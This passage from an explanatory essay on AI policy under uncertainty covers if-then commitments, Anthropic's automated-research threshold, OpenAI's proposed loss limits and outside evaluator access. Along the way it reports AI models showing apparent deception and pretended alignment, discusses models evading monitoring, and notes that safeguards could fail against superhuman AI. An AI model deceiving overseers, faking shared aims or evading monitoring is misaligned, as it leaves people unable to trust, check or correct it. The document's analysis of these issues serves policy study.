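Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from cybersecurity. Tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them. They admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since for a while teenagers could take down major websites. But people could repair those websites and learn from the attacks.

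Resilience is more convincing against misuse than against a takeover by AI, because the first failure to prevent a takeover could be final, leaving society no chance to adapt. *AI 2027* accepts that safeguards outside the model can control weaker systems, but expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

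Resilience also needs many agencies, companies and legislators to work together, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by decree. Kapoor and Narayanan think this helps explain why the federal government had taken no concrete action even on the measures both camps support. The White House has since acted on at least one of those measures by telling developers to hire outside auditors.

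### When the disagreement is about values

People can agree on every forecast and still want different policies. Suppose two ministers both put the chance of a dangerous world at 5%, but one considers the catastrophe 100 times as bad as the cost of the precaution and the other considers it only 10 times as bad. By the thresholds in the previous section, the first should act now and the second should do nothing. More evidence about AI would lead them to choose the same plan only if it changed their probability estimates enough.

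People who disagree about AI policy can test whether they disagree about facts or values by asking what each would do with the other's probabilities. If each would then choose the other's policy, they disagree about facts. If not, at least part of the dispute is about values, such as how much future generations count or how much freedom is worth giving up for safety. Grace and wolajacy disagree about a factual question, whether AI development would recover from a pause. But wolajacy's willingness to accept a moderate risk of extinction for the sake of superintelligence is a value judgement.

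Analysts can include such differences in their calculations. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* applies the regret rule to disagreements about both the climate and the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. The rule identifies the policy with the smallest maximum regret across a range of rates, but someone still has to choose which rates to include.

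Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that people with many different values can accept. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle favours leaving AI companies alone when the evidence is disputed. But someone who thinks those companies are endangering their life could also reasonably reject a decision to let them continue.

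## Commitments that wait for evidence, and ways to get the evidence sooner

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if a particular sign of it appears. Suppose the tent for Ana and Ben's wedding costs 4,000 euros instead of 1,000. Rain without a tent would still cost 10,000, so the tent is now worth ordering only if the chance of rain is above 40%. Ana, at 60%, would order it, and Ben, at 20%, would not. The weather service can't help them before the 10 June deadline, but a cruder sign might come sooner, because the storm would have to pass a lighthouse far out at sea. They agree to order the tent if the lighthouse keeper reports a gale by noon on 9 June, and otherwise to do without it.

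This is an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a specified action if specified evidence appears. Its parts are an indicator (the wind at the lighthouse), a threshold (a gale), someone to measure it (the keeper) and a promised action (ordering the tent). It also has to leave enough time to carry out the action. A gale on 12 June would be equally good evidence about the weather, but Ana and Ben could no longer get a tent.

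Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the idea of if-then commitments for AI in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction*. In the usual form, a developer promises that if a model has a given capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky argued that people can adopt such promises without agreeing on "whether major AI risks are imminent". The newsletter Transformer also credits METR, Paul Christiano and the British government with originating the idea. By the time Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to.

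### What kind of trigger both sides can accept

In the precaution example, the two camps would have to agree on what evidence would justify acting. A precaution taken late costs 1 and removes a quarter of a risk that would cost 100, so it is worth taking if the probability of danger is above 4%. A sceptic who puts that probability at 0.12% would reach 4% only after seeing evidence about 35 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. If the two sides find a test result that would appear in 35% of dangerous worlds and 1% of safe ones, and agree to act on it, the sceptic can expect to take the precaution about 1% of the time and roughly break even.

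A worried person who puts the risk at 20% expects to gain about 1.7 from the promise, compared with 9 from acting at once. The promise is worth less because the trigger misses 65% of dangerous worlds and the action comes late in the rest. The worried person should therefore accept the promise only if the sceptic would otherwise do nothing.

The two sides must still agree on how strongly the trigger indicates danger, even though they no longer have to agree on how likely the danger is. This can be just as hard. For example, people interpret the same benchmark score differently.

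### How early the trigger has to be

A trigger has to go off well before the danger, because measuring the indicator and putting safeguards in place both take time. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, the latest safe trigger is:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(total delay / doubling time)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month's work. The table shows the latest safe trigger for each of three delays.

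| Total delay between reaching the trigger and having safeguards | If the time horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95 hours | 57 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 20 months (2 to measure, 18 for a law to start) | 5 hours | 9 minutes |

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026, which is already past the 5-hour trigger. A government that relies on a law with an 18-month delay can't promise to pass it when that trigger is met. It has to pass the law now or find a faster measure.

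Faster progress can also make a trigger that once seemed early enough too late. Suppose safeguards take 12 months to prepare after the trigger. A trigger at 20 hours is just early enough if the horizon doubles every four months, but if it starts doubling every two months, AI reaches 160 hours six months before the safeguards are ready. Setting the trigger lower would help, but it will also cause more false alarms.

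### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's if-then commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained progress it made without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

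In August 2026, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than twofold, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of its report. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The two readings differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic had published its best guess while METR was pointing to a serious possibility. An estimate of 1.97 is so close to the threshold of 2 that the chance it was crossed depends on the margin of error. If the figure was as uncertain as METR's later estimate from benchmarks, which had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true value was above 2 was about 45%. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and Zinner reports that most of the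 relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. The phrase "observe or expect" leaves unclear how sure the company has to be.

The cause of the speed-up was also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the faster progress of 2025, but it thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing.

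METR could accept that the threshold might have been crossed and still consider the risk low, because the threshold is meant to leave a margin. Models that double the pace of research are still far from replacing researchers.

Anthropic changed its position within weeks. On 2 November, it told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it filed another amendment, saying it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research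 as a whole.

Under the policy, Anthropic now plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than its outside bug hunters do. None of these steps would by itself slow development. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accuses Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself.

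Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast instead of waiting for benchmarks to confirm the doubling, because the research behind those results is already finished by the time they appear. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. Zinner also found no announcement of the decision apart from the filing.

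### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a stricter kind of commitment in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the leading developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that a developer would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

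When nobody knows the answer, development continues as planned under Anthropic's threshold until a warning appears, but it stops under OpenAI's limits until someone has shown that the next step is safe. If the evidence is slow to arrive, as it usually is in these disputes, Anthropic's rule favours the sceptics and OpenAI's favours people who are worried.

The proposed measure, *perplexity*, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies commit not to cross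 common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Such forecasts could give a limit based on loss some of the margin it needs.

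But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where developers train it to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. If the index uses the same scale as AECI, such a limit would also have missed the gain from GPT-4o to o1, which equals about a year of Anthropic's progress at its pace before October 2025.

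Kaplan also expects that companies could game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but it stays just as capable. They would lose almost nothing by doing so. And if limits apply only to pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give AI the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

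He would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger but harder to measure. An index of overall capability depends on tests that can become too easy for newer models, and even METR's team could only roughly estimate the speed-up. Loss is precise but leaves out much of what matters, so a workable limit probably needs both kinds of measure.

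### How triggers fail

An indicator can stop working just when a company needs it. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning its models had become too capable for the tests to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers on the company's report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident" that it had not reached the doubling.

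Companies may then have to rely on opinion. In a February report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

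A company can also redefine its threshold or drop it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories in 2025. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between late April and early July 2026, and has revised its definition of the automated-research threshold. A revision doesn't necessarily weaken a policy. In May, METR complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of a large speed-up before full automation, and the July version covers that danger. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies that show what changed.

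*Retroactive if-then commitments* criticizes the whole approach more harshly. It imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its makers' aims. AI models have since done these things or come close, and nobody has paused. The argument is unfair to companies in one respect, since they never made those promises. A trigger as loose as "what looks like deception" would also go off for harmless laboratory results. But the argument does show how easily people get used to events that once seemed alarming.

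Evidence that arrives after the deadline can't inform the decision, even if the threshold was right. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later. At twice the old pace, that is long enough for progress that would once have taken more than seven months. Anthropic told investors that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. There is no public evidence that either delay caused harm, but a developer that needs to act within weeks can't wait four months for an assessment.

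Finally, a company may keep its promise while its rivals carry on. Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, about which the company says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." There is no documented case of an AI company stopping at its own trigger and being overtaken by a rival that didn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and argues that rivals copy good practices because those practices help attract staff. Rivals may copy practices that require little sacrifice, but they are much less likely to copy a long delay. This is one reason Amodei now wants some of these measures in law, including speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI.

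### Letting outsiders in

Since much of the missing evidence is inside AI companies, the most direct way to get it sooner is to give outside evaluators access. METR's work with Anthropic in the second half of 2026 shows how much the evidence evaluators can examine depends on the terms of that access. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mostly used information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. METR had the widest access for the acceleration assessment it published in November.

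| Published | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September: Mythos 5.1 | Data from Anthropic, one staff interview, and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it before METR signed off |
| 20 October: misalignment | The internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part (it did neither) |
| 5 November: acceleration | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so |

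The review with the narrowest access came out without redactions, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence from the review with the widest access. This is understandable, because the most informative data are often the most useful to a competitor. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR's right to disclose where a redaction affected its findings is therefore important, because readers can then at least see how much they are taking on trust.

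A government could see more of the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to read METR's full report. Legislators could then act on evidence the public can't see, though voters would have to trust them as well as METR.

Assessors can help most with the dispute over whether AI is speeding up AI research. They learn when a model becomes available to a company's own staff, which may be long before its release, and some models are never released. But permanent access would mainly save the weeks METR needed to set up and carry out its investigation. Telling a new trend from a jump would still take months of data.

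Indicators that change earlier could save more time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic wants assessors from several organisations to monitor these figures. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, for example, rose sharply within six months, which is too short for a benchmark trend to become clear. But these indicators change early partly because they measure something further from the outcome, and Narayanan objects to them for that reason.

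### Rules that produce evidence

Twenty researchers, including Narayanan, proposed in July 2025 that governments write policies that generate evidence as well as respond to it. They also recommended if-then rules, because people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still work together on the response. Governments already use such rules in fiscal policy and disaster planning.

They want companies to publish more about their safety practices and how people use their models, to the public as well as governments. Usage figures would bear most directly on the question of how AI affects jobs, because researchers can rarely tell which employers have adopted it. If companies reported use by industry and type of task, and statistics offices could match that to employers' records, researchers could repeat the Danish comparison of adopters with other firms every year. That would help separate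 the effects of AI from those of a general slump. Growth statistics would still take a long time to show a modest change.

For harm caused by AI, they recommend that governments monitor incidents after systems are released. There are still no rules on who must report, what counts as an incident or who must be told. The United States already runs an incident database for cyberattacks. A similar one for AI could show fairly quickly whether misuse is becoming more common. It could also collect near misses for a panel to judge, so that forecasters could be scored on events less severe than a disaster.

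Outside researchers could find some of these problems before anyone gets hurt, but companies' terms of service often hinder them. To measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, a researcher usually has to break its safeguards and risk a ban or a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a *safe harbour*, which would protect people who follow agreed rules and report their findings responsibly. This protection would help settle the dispute over how well safeguards on released models work sooner, but it wouldn't give anyone access to the unreleased models that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

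Employees do have that access. Anthropic has a policy that lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy and forbids retaliation against them. As its title suggests, it covers noncompliance, so an employee who thinks the scaling policy itself is too weak would need other protection. A law could provide that protection at every developer, including any that tried to keep an intelligence explosion secret. Whistleblowers could reveal a secret intelligence explosion months before benchmarks or product launches did, but a government can't schedule a disclosure or rely on one as a trigger.

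The twenty researchers also want governments to encourage testing before release, with testers disclosing who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results. This would produce the evidence that Blake and Yael, the pair from the 2023 collaboration, considered most useful for their dispute about catastrophe. A report of dangerous capabilities could then come sooner, but it would widen their disagreement. If evaluators had found no dangerous capabilities by the end of 2030, better testing would make that result more convincing, but Blake and Yael would still have to wait until then for it.
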